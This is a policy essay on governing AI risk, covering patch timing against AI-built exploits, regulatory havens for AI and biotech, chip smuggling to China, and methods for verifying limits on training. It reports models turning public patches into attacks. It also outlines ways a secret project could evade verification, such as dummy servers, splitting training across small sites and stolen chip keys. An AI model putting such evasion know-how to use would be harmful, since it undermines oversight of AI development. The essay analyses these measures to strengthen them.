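After a developer writes a patch, every user still has to install it. Most cyberattacks exploit known flaws that the victim has not patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Companies often have to test an update first so that it doesn't crash their systems, and many updates require shutting something down.

A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Finding the flaw from a patch used to take scarce experts, but Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches into working attacks by itself. Epoch AI got similar results with GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. The model built attacks from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, for roughly $1,000 each.

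| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model catches up with a closed one at hacking (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Organisations patch a flaw that attackers exploit (Moody's, October 2026) | About 3 months |
| Attackers exploit a newly disclosed flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents (Digital Today) | 20 hours |
| Mythos Preview builds the slowest of its eight Windows attacks (Axios) | 5.7 hours |

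The buffer looks long enough if defenders start when a capability first appears. But once a flaw is public, attackers exploit it much faster than most organisations fix it.

Anthropic has responded by cutting the time it normally gives maintainers before publishing a serious flaw from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027 (Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026)). It argues that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so keeping it secret for months no longer protects anyone. This is probably right for a web browser that updates itself. Suppliers of software for power stations and other critical infrastructure can't always meet the deadline, so Anthropic will agree a separate timetable with them.

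So far, the surge in discovered vulnerabilities has not led to a similar surge in attacks. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. The flaws may not be very useful to criminals, or early access may have worked and most of the important ones were fixed in time.

### Threats that defence covers poorly

Defence works best when failures are small and frequent, because people can learn from them. It works less well against a pathogen that spreads from person to person, because a single release could do widespread damage. If 100 groups each had a 1% chance of releasing one successfully, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. Faster vaccines, better masks and disease monitoring would then have to contain the damage. During the COVID-19 pandemic, regulators first authorised a fully tested vaccine nearly 11 months after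 the virus's genome was published.

For such threats it makes sense to restrict access as well. Anderljung and Hazell argue in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that limits on some capabilities will become increasingly necessary as models improve. Anderljung also co-wrote the paper on societal adaptation, which presents defence as a complement to such limits.

Defences do little against some harms. Bernardi and colleagues note that people have already used open-weight models to make sexual images of children and of adults who never consented. No software patch protects the victims, and once the images are online, removing every copy is close to impossible. Poorer organisations will also stay exposed even where good defences exist. A small town's water company may have nobody to install an update, let alone apply for early access to a frontier model.

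Toner does not expect adaptation to be enough if AI advances so fast that several new dangers arrive within a few years. She also excludes from her argument the risk that people lose control of AI systems smarter than they are, because societies have long experience of criminals with better tools but none of losing control in this way. Defences at Hugging Face, for example, could not have changed how OpenAI was testing its agents.

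## Whether strict rules drive risky research to permissive countries

A strict rule on testing might have prevented the Hugging Face hack. But opponents of such rules warn that developers would run the same tests in another country, with even less supervision.

### When moving pays

Suppose one country restricts an activity and another permits it, ignores it or cannot stop it. By moving to the other country, a company saves s a year in compliance costs and delays. It also loses c a year because customers, suppliers and skilled staff are harder to reach from there. The move itself costs K, and the company expects the safe haven to last T years. Leaving interest aside, the move pays when

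(s − c) × T > K.

In an invented example, a clinic that moves to a permissive country saves €3 million a year but loses €1 million a year in income. If the move costs €2 million, the clinic breaks even after one year. A frontier developer that saves €500 million a year by skipping tests but loses €5 billion a year in sales would be worse off, even if moving were free and the country stayed permissive forever.

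Governments can change this calculation. The country with the strict rule can raise c by refusing to buy what the company makes abroad, and a host country that might change its policy lowers T. But once customers and jobs start to leave, the country with the strict rule also comes under pressure to relax it.

Even if some research moves abroad, a strict rule may still reduce the total danger. Economists call the share of a reduction at home that reappears abroad leakage. If leakage is 30% and the work is twice as dangerous abroad, the move cancels 60% of the rule's benefit. If the work is four times as dangerous there, the rule increases the total danger, because the added danger abroad is 1.2 times the reduction at home (0.3 × 4).

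People who warn that strict rules will drive research abroad often confuse three different things. A company may relocate by closing a laboratory and reopening it in another country. New work may grow in permissive countries without anybody moving, and some of that growth would have happened anyway. Companies also threaten to leave and then stay. Such threats are easy to make and may still weaken the rule.

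### American stem-cell research after 2001

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists usually obtain these cells by destroying embryos. They could still use other money, but the federal government paid for most basic biomedical research at universities. Around the same time Roger Pedersen, a noted stem-cell scientist, left California for Britain, citing political uncertainty. He had decided to leave before Bush's announcement, but many people feared that others would follow.

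Surveys suggested that strict rules might drive research to permissive countries. In *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (2006), Levine compared 365 American stem-cell scientists with 1,029 scientists in less controversial fields. Among laboratory heads, 34% of the stem-cell scientists said they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% of the others. In a related article, quoted in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), Levine found that stem-cell laboratory heads were 5.3 times as likely to have received a job offer from abroad in the past year.

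A job offer doesn't always lead to a move, though, and scientists in a fashionable field will get more offers whatever the law. The addresses on scientists' published papers suggest that few of them left. Moves abroad rose in 2003, but not by a statistically significant amount, and soon fell again. In November 2004, California voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research. Among embryonic stem-cell scientists who changed cities, the share going to California rose from about 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006.

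In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated that the policy left American stem cell research output 35% to 40% below where it would otherwise have been. They compared citations to the field's founding papers with citations to early papers on RNA interference, another new field, which the policy did not affect. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Output then recovered because elite universities found other money and scientists worked with foreign partners.

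Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, followed the field for longer and counted 1,847 papers up to 2010. American scientists contributed to 34% of them, the same share as in RNA interference research. They did somewhat less of the work to create new cell lines, which Bush's policy targeted most directly, while scientists in permissive countries did more.

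Countries with tighter restrictions, such as Germany and Japan, did much worse:

| Where the authors worked | Share of embryonic stem-cell papers | Share of RNA interference papers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 34% |
| Countries with restrictive policies | 11% | 25% |
| Countries with permissive policies | 54% | 37% |

Strict rules did change where stem cell research happened, mostly because new work began in permissive countries. Some scientists in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance had given them an opening. But permissive laws alone did not attract many Americans. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that China appealed mainly to American scientists from the Chinese diaspora.

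### Clinics that moved and clinics that didn't

Celltex, a company in Houston, took stem cells from patients, grew more of them in a laboratory and injected them back. In September 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the company that these cells were drugs and needed the agency's approval. Celltex stopped, and four months later told customers that it expected to offer the treatment in Mexico "very soon", according to Scientific American's *Controversial Stem Cell Company Moves Treatment out of U.S.*

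Celltex moved only the last step, injecting the cells, to a hospital it leased in Cancún, where it charged $13,000 for a single infusion, as Courthouse News reported. It still grew and stored the cells in Houston, and it pitched them to 115 people in a hotel ballroom there. Its customers were mostly American, according to The Scientist, so the company lost very little by moving.

A company doesn't need to move to a permissive country if nobody enforces the rules at home. Most sellers of unproven stem-cell treatments, for example, never left the United States. UC Irvine's *Businesses selling non-FDA-approved stem cell products grew four-fold in five years* (2021) describes a count by the bioethicist Leigh Turner, who found 1,480 such businesses running 2,754 clinics in the United States, up from 351 businesses five years earlier. The country now had more of these clinics than any other, including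 the older destinations for stem-cell tourism. Turner thought the market had grown beyond what regulators could handle.

State governments then relaxed their own rules under pressure, though they cannot cancel the FDA's powers. Texas loosened its stem-cell law in 2017. In 2025 Florida allowed doctors to treat orthopaedic conditions, wounds and pain with stem-cell therapies that the FDA has not approved (Florida Senate's *CS/CS/SB 1768 — Stem Cell Therapy* (2025)). Supporters argued that patients were having to travel abroad and that Florida could win some of the medical tourism business (Florida Politics' *Florida expands access to regenerative medicine with new stem cell therapy law*).

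### Gene therapy in Próspera

Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, uses permissive rules to attract companies. It offers business tax rates as low as 1%, and more than 300 companies have set up there, Pharmaceutical Technology reported in December 2025. One is Minicircle, a Texan company whose gene therapy is supposed to build muscle and slow ageing by raising levels of a protein called follistatin. The treatment cost $25,000, and Minicircle had published no trial data when Fortune (2023) looked into it.

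Another company, Unlimited Bio, brought a gene therapy to market within six months of incorporating in Próspera. It could do so because Russia had approved the same therapy in 2011 for poor circulation in the legs. Its chief executive, Ivan Morgunov, told Pharmaceutical Technology that he doubts American or European regulators would approve such treatments based on data from Próspera. Most of the company's patients come from outside Honduras. A company whose customers can fly in and pay cash can tolerate giving up the big regulated markets, but doing so would ruin an ordinary drug company.

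The zone's legal position has always been shaky. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a hostile account, reports that the Supreme Court struck down an earlier version of the zones in October 2012. Congress removed four of the judges that December and passed a new constitutional amendment a month later. A later Congress repealed the law authorizing them in 2022, and the court ruled against the zones again in 2024.

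Próspera is still in Honduras and is pursuing an arbitration claim against the country for $10.7 billion (El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026)), more than a quarter of Honduras's annual economic output. A government that invites a haven in may therefore find it very expensive to close. In July 2026, Próspera announced that Merck Life Science intended to work with it on biotechnology (El Heraldo's *Próspera Biohub anuncia intención de Merck Life Science para impulsar biotecnología* (2026)).

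### Dangerous viruses and edited babies

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and the controversial kind can make a virus more dangerous. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease in mammals. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions. It ended in December 2017, when officials began reviewing risky proposals individually instead.

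The pause did not drive American-funded experiments on bat coronaviruses to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, though critics often connect the two. The US National Institutes of Health had approved the grant before the pause began. The grant supported experiments while the pause was in force, and officials decided that they fell outside it, a decision that some scientists strongly dispute. The case is better evidence of weak supervision of foreign partners than of research moving abroad.

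In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. A laboratory that depends on American grants will probably have to stop, but one with Chinese government money can continue, and American officials lose any right the grant gave them to ask about its work.

The case of He Jiankui is a warning to anyone who relies on a country being permissive. In November 2018 He, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Some foreign commentators had regarded China as a place where such work could go ahead. Chinese guidelines already forbade implanting edited embryos, but breaking them carried no criminal penalties.

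The announcement caused outrage in China and abroad. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. The court found that his team had forged ethics documents. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. The work had embarrassed China internationally and brought it very little benefit. He was a Chinese scientist working at home, so his research hadn't relocated, but a foreign scientist who had moved to Shenzhen to do the same thing would have badly misjudged how long officials would tolerate it.

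### Pollution havens and flags of convenience

Economists have studied for decades whether environmental rules push dirty industries abroad. Early studies found little effect. In a 1995 review, *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, Adam Jaffe and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence that regulation had seriously harmed American competitiveness. For most industries, pollution control was a small part of total costs.

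Later work found larger effects by looking at how costs changed within industries. In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 industries between 1977 and 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution control costs rose most. For the 20 industries most affected by regulation, the increase in net imports that Levinson and Taylor attributed to regulation equalled more than half of the total growth in trade.

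The effect also depends on how easily an industry can move. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), by Josh Ederington, Levinson and Jenny Minier, found that many of the most polluting industries are the hardest to move, which helps explain why earlier averages looked so small. A frontier data centre is also expensive to move once built. But unlike a steel mill, it can send its output abroad almost for free, so the next one can go wherever there is enough electricity and a licence for the chips.

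In one case, researchers traced how a stricter rule in one country shifted harm to people in another. A much tighter US limit on lead in the air took effect in 2009. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (2022) that lead levels fell near American battery-recycling plants while exports of used batteries to Mexico rose. Newborns' health worsened within two miles of the Mexican recycling plants.

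A shipowner can change a ship's legal home much more cheaply than a company can move a factory. The owner files papers and pays fees to register the ship in a country with light rules, known as a flag of convenience, and can keep the same crew and customers. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register nearly half of the world's shipping tonnage.

European governments found a partial way to deal with shipowners who register in permissive countries after the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-registered tanker, broke up off Brittany in 1978. Under a 1982 agreement, they inspect foreign ships in their own ports and can detain dangerous ones. An owner can still register a ship in Liberia, but the ship can be inspected when it unloads in Rotterdam. The EU AI Act similarly applies to companies that sell AI systems in Europe, wherever they are based.

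### Threats to leave

AI developers have repeatedly suggested that regulation might drive them out. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that a California safety bill, SB 1047, could push engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, though he had other objections to it.

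In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because of opposition to the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave, and in its settlement with Attorney General Bonta it promised to stay. Bonta sued the company a year later.

A company could move from California to Texas fairly easily, but federal law would still apply to it. California's rules might still apply too, as long as the company had customers there.

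### Could a frontier developer leave the United States?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the federal government could easily stop a leading developer from moving abroad. To escape American control, the company would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it.

Chips are the hardest asset for an AI company to move abroad. Under American law, taking controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company still owns them. The president can tighten export controls and use emergency powers over foreign transactions without asking Congress. Redwood Research notes that smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time, while a frontier company would need to move millions.

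The company could instead abandon its American assets and start again. It would then need new chips, and the US government could press manufacturers not to supply them, as it did with Huawei. Any bank that wanted to do business in the United States would have to avoid the company, so even paying salaries would be difficult. The essay compares the likely political reaction to what would happen if Lockheed Martin announced a move to Canada.

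Readers raised several objections in the comments:

- **A company could move its headquarters to Europe and keep renting American data centres.** This is true, but it would not achieve much, because the US government could still cut off the computing power.

- **Export law may not cover model weights.** The essay says that moving a company's intellectual property would be illegal. That now looks too strong, since the November chip rule repealed the specific controls on exporting the weights of advanced closed models. A president could restore them quickly, but perhaps not before somebody had copied a file.

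- **Staff can leave.** Former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French developer Mistral, and Washington did not object. The essay's author agrees that people can go, but doubts that they could compete without the chips, the money and the intellectual property they left behind.

- **The government already lets Nvidia sell chips to China.** The author replies that those sales earn money for an American company, whereas a developer's departure would take profits away.

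- **Over a few years, the location of new chips matters more than the location of old ones.** A developer could put each new data centre abroad until little remained in America.

The last of these is the most serious. The essay expects a backlash against gradual departures too, but the US government has approved very large AI data centres in the Gulf, and it would be hard to say which one marked the change from expansion to departure. American companies and export licences still control much of that capacity. The danger would grow if the data centres' owners stopped depending on either.

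A company that wanted to leave would also struggle to find a host country rich enough to finance frontier AI and independent enough to resist American pressure. One commenter put venture capital investment in 2025 at about $340 billion in the United States and $58 billion in Europe. China has the money and the independence, but an American developer that moved there would still be subject to a powerful government.

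The essay is convincing about a sudden exit, but its argument depends on a president who wants to stop the company. It also doesn't cover research that a small team could do with a few rented servers.

### How companies and governments respond to each other

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model regulation as a game in which a government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or extends enforcement, perhaps by applying its law abroad. As a last move, companies can withdraw from the market. Throughout, countries also compete for investment, which lets companies play them against each other.

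In this model, leaving is just one way a company can respond, and often an expensive one. A company may gain more by persuading the government to weaken the rule it is writing. Lancieri and colleagues say Mistral partly succeeded in doing this in the EU.

Governments can reduce arbitrage by applying their own rules to everything that enters their market. But if every country does this, companies have to build a separate product for each, which costs more and slows the spread of useful technology. Lancieri (*AI regulation*, 2025) suggests that clubs of countries with similar interests may respond by seeking common rules, but expects conflicting national interests and high stakes to hinder this and push governments towards isolationism. The paper's model predicts the general direction of events but doesn't estimate how many developers would move for a given increase in cost.

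Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of United Nations University, is more alarmed in *The AI Governance Arbitrage*. He compares AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. He warns that developers might move to places with fewer restrictions if safety audits seem too burdensome, and that avoiding safety rules could become a competitive advantage. He recommends that countries recognise each other's core safety standards and require developers to keep records that regulators can audit.

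Marwala names no developer that has moved. The merchants in his example also had an easier choice than OpenAI would, because they could dock down the coast and still sell in the king's towns. The developer Redwood Research describes would lose its suppliers and its bank as well as its old base.

### What AI companies have actually moved

No leading American developer is known to have moved its headquarters or main research abroad to escape safety rules. They have had little reason to, since the United States is already more permissive than Europe. Lancieri and colleagues suggest that Trump's 2025 order cancelling earlier AI safety measures may have encouraged companies to shift work to the United States.

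Companies have withheld products instead of moving their research. Meta and Apple delayed or avoided some AI launches in Europe, citing legal uncertainty, according to Lancieri and colleagues. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, does not give companies based in the EU the right to use the models directly. Apple complained mainly about competition law, so its delay is poor evidence about the effects of safety rules.

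The best examples of AI work moving because of regulation involve Chinese companies and American trade restrictions. Chinese developers rented Nvidia chips in South-east Asia because they could not buy them at home. Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents on other companies' models, moved its headquarters and key engineers from China to Singapore in 2025, after American limits on investment in Chinese AI complicated its fundraising. It had few staff and did not need to move a data centre. Meta agreed to buy Manus that December, and Beijing opened a review of the sale within weeks.

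American developers are also building abroad, especially in the Gulf. They do so mostly for cheap energy, local investment and fast construction, but also because permits and grid connections are slow at home, partly due to regulation. This isn't good evidence that they are going abroad to avoid safety tests.

### Where AI havens are most likely

The older cases suggest that havens attract small teams with cheap equipment and customers who will travel or buy online. The host also has to gain enough to put up with foreign complaints. These are rough judgements about four kinds of AI work:

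| Activity | What has to move | What a host gains | Chance of a haven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | A large staff and a huge number of chips | Investment and power, but a dispute with Washington | Low, unless a rich state builds up its own capacity |
| Research on more efficient training methods | A few experts and modest computing power | Prestige and skilled jobs | High |
| Selling an AI service that is illegal elsewhere | A small company and rented servers | Fees and taxes | High, until victims' governments complain |
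| Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model | One person and a server | Almost nothing | The person may not need one |

Research on training methods is the biggest problem for a treaty like MIRI's, which would restrict such work everywhere. The stem-cell evidence suggests that if a few capable countries stayed out, they would gain ground mainly by funding their own scientists rather than by recruiting from California. Over time, that research would also reduce the computing power a developer needed, which would lower the cost of moving.

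A strict American rule would probably drive far fewer large training runs abroad than companies threaten. Europe has less control over chips and relies more on controlling access to its market, so it risks losing products and perhaps some start-ups. Either government can make leaving less attractive by applying the same rule to imported services, as European ports apply their rules to visiting ships. That works only if officials can tell where the work happened and who did it.

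## Whether smuggling and secret projects can be detected

Any limit on AI work abroad depends on finding the chips. The best evidence on how well governments do this comes from smuggling into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into the country by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power, and roughly what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

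Epoch's 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the low end, smuggling was a useful supplement to the chips China bought legally or made itself, while at the high end it supplied most of China's AI compute. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rented in other countries.

### Counting the same chips twice

Epoch made two separate estimates of total chip smuggling to China, one based on chips that leave the lawful supply chain and the other on chips that reach buyers.

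Epoch's diversion estimate starts with 12 cases from 2024 and 2025, described by prosecutors or journalists, that together involve about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduces this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. Its median estimate is 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of that range comes from one assumption, the share of smuggling that investigators and reporters detect. Suppose 140,000 of the chips in the known cases reached China. If they detect 80% of smuggling, the true total is 175,000 chips. At 25% it is 560,000, and at 10% it is 1.4 million.

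Epoch's central guess is that 25% of chip smuggling is detected. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, though a footnote puts the upper end at 60%. Epoch bases this on tax evasion and corporate fraud, where authorities detect about 25% and 33% of cases. It expects a higher rate for chips than for some other smuggling because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier sales. These comparisons are sensible, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

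The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by what each one sells. Selling these chips is legal there, so the sellers look for customers fairly openly and reporters can find them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors. For that year Epoch assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips, and adds about a fifth for chips that buyers import through their own schemes. The method gives a median of 700,000 for the two years combined, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

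The two estimates overlap, which is reassuring. Epoch combines them by averaging random draws from each, so errors in one partly cancel errors in the other and the final range narrows. But if both estimates are wrong in the same direction, the real uncertainty is wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Two earlier estimates came out somewhat lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, made one for 2024. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk then extended it to 2025. The table gives each in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets:

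| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Starts from the CNAS estimate | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates are closer if you count chips instead of computing power. Epoch estimates 169,000 chips for 2024 and CNAS estimates 136,000, but Epoch thinks more of them were recent, powerful models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch borrowed parts of its resale model from CNAS, and ChinaTalk built directly on the CNAS figure.

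### The Supermicro case

Two cases make up almost 90% of the computing power on Epoch's list, so the reliability of the total depends largely on the strength of the evidence for them.

The larger case concerns Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, one of its founders, Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that between 2024 and 2025 the men had a company in South-east Asia buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers and pretend to be the user, and that a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

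To fool auditors, they allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working dummy servers. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies before an inspection by the US Commerce Department. An inspector who only counted boxes could easily have missed this, but switching on a random sample of the servers would probably have exposed it.

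Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive. On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei Shao, who is also a fugitive. They say he used his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and customers in China (The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026)). Supermicro is not a defendant.

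Sun's plea is good evidence that the conspiracy existed, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China. The March indictment gives a figure for only one period, a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went there. Epoch allows for this uncertainty by assuming that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

### The missing Megaspeed chips

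The case against Megaspeed, the Singapore company that the United States blacklisted in November, is less certain. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia had found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so might have gone to China or been in a warehouse that nobody had checked.

*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that two of the eight data centre operators Nvidia claimed to have visited had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and found missing hardware there, but did not say how many chips it had found.

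American officials noticed Megaspeed long before the public did. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Department of Justice and the Commerce Department (Department of Justice, 2026). Its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials in June 2025, the same month Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list. The investigation and Nvidia's ban apparently did not stop shipments to Megaspeed. Stanciuc writes that Malaysian trade records show the company importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025.

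Prosecutors say the men charged in the December indictment diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed, which is not a defendant. Epoch had treated Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases because they seemed to involve different suppliers. If the prosecutors are right, Epoch's list may include some chips twice.

### Smaller cases and the official count

Alan Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. The Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* says they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch counts only the 1,776 H100s that the plea deal indicates reached China. Prosecutors accuse another man in the same investigation of having workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN".

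Sellers catch some smugglers before any chips ship. Prosecutors say that in October 2023 three people ordered 750 servers for $170 million through fake buyers in Thailand, but one company's compliance checks stopped the deal (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

By mid-November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations, according to the joint statement. These are accusations, and they are little help in estimating how much smuggling investigators missed. The authorities may have found most of the big networks or only the careless ones.

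### Money, staff and willingness to act

The Bureau of Industry and Security has a budget of $235 million for 2026 (Torres, 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). That is less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case, and the bureau also has to issue licences and watch for goods going to Russia and Iran.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's resources are growing quickly. The bureau planned to spend $158.1 million on defence-related export enforcement in 2026, up from $54.7 million in 2024, according to its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). For 2027 the administration has asked Congress for $450 million in total. The request includes 290 more enforcement agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the bureau had no long-term plan for its workforce,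 although its funded positions grew from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024.

More agents should find more smugglers, but it should take time. A lawyer who defends companies in these cases told Gerut that most investigations take years to develop. The policy analyst Jack Burnham therefore argues in CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026) that sellers should examine customers more closely before a sale. He points out that American export law does not stop a Chinese firm from buying the chips inside the United States.

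The government also has to act on what it finds. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China (The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026)). CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reports that some former Commerce officials also allege that it failed to act on evidence of smuggling. But the joint statement credits the department's "proactive monitoring" with starting the investigation. If the critics are right, the United States had a better chance of detecting this smuggling than its record suggests.

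### How small can a secret training run be?

Suppose that some of the missing chips are in a secret laboratory, which wants to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, the point at which the MIRI draft treaty would ban new training runs. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. The time the run takes is

total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip).

With 1,000 chips, that takes 10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The table compares this with a much smaller and a much larger cluster. It assumes that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and the cooling.

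| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | About five years | 22 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1.4 megawatts |
| 100,000 | Seven hours | 140 megawatts |

MIRI's figure of two years for 16 chips implies that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, which an H100 can reach only by using less precise numbers.

The smallest cluster is easy to hide but not very useful, because the model would be five years out of date by the time training finished. The largest needs as much electricity as a small city, and a rival would probably see the building work, cooling equipment and power lines in satellite images.

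The middle case, a laboratory with a thousand chips, is the difficult one. The chips would use about as much power as 1,000 American homes and fit in an ordinary warehouse. They would be only 0.15% of Epoch's central estimate of the chips smuggled into China, so the United States could not tell from even a much better estimate of the total whether such a laboratory existed.

Those 1,000 chips would take almost eight years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which California's law starts to apply. For now, a secret project at the frontier would therefore have to be large.

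Better algorithms reduce this protection. If training kept getting three times more efficient each year, after two years 111 chips in 14 standard servers could train a model that matches the old 10²⁴ FLOP model in 29 days. The run would use about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so inspectors relying on the ban's threshold alone would have no reason to stop it.

Splitting training across many sites also makes detection harder. The laboratory could put its 1,000 chips in 63 buildings, each with no more than the 16 chips that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored facilities. Each building would use about 22 kilowatts. Training would be slower because the sites would exchange updates over connections much slower than the cables inside a data centre, but researchers keep finding ways to make these exchanges smaller and less frequent.

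### Tracking chips instead of buildings

MIRI's Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track AI chips than search for hidden data centres. Few companies make these chips, so governments could register each chip at the factory and then check that it stays where its owner says it is.

Inspectors could check for smuggling and secret projects by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start immediately if the host country let the inspectors in. The Supermicro case suggests that inspectors should also test whether the servers work.

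A chip could instead prove its location remotely. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. If the reply comes back within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. Anyone who extracts the key can make another device answer in the chip's place, so existing chips would probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method.

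### Checking what the chips are doing

A chip's location does not show what the chip is being used for, so the operator of a data centre full of registered chips could still carry out a forbidden training run between lawful jobs.

Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that the computing an owner declares is what the owner says it is, and that there is no undeclared computing, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. They propose six largely independent layers of checks. In the table, the first six rows are theirs and the last two are the methods for tracking chips:

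| Method | What it provides | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A protected record of what each chip has run | Chips without the features, or with a secret flaw that the maker added |
| Devices that tap the network | A copy of the data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | Chips at sites without the devices |
| Power meters and other sensors | A measure of how hard the chips worked | A forbidden run that looks like permitted work |
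| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from people inside the project | A small, loyal team |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | People who lie well |
| National intelligence | Information from spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Projects that spies cannot get into |
| Physical inspections | A count of chips at declared sites | Undeclared sites and convincing dummies |
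| Remote location checks | A rough location for each chip | A chip whose key somebody has stolen |

Baker and colleagues think any of their six verification layers could verify compliance by itself if governments implemented it fully. Combining them would make cheating harder, because a developer that tampered with its power meters would also have to keep its engineers quiet. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images less robust and treat them as supplementary evidence.

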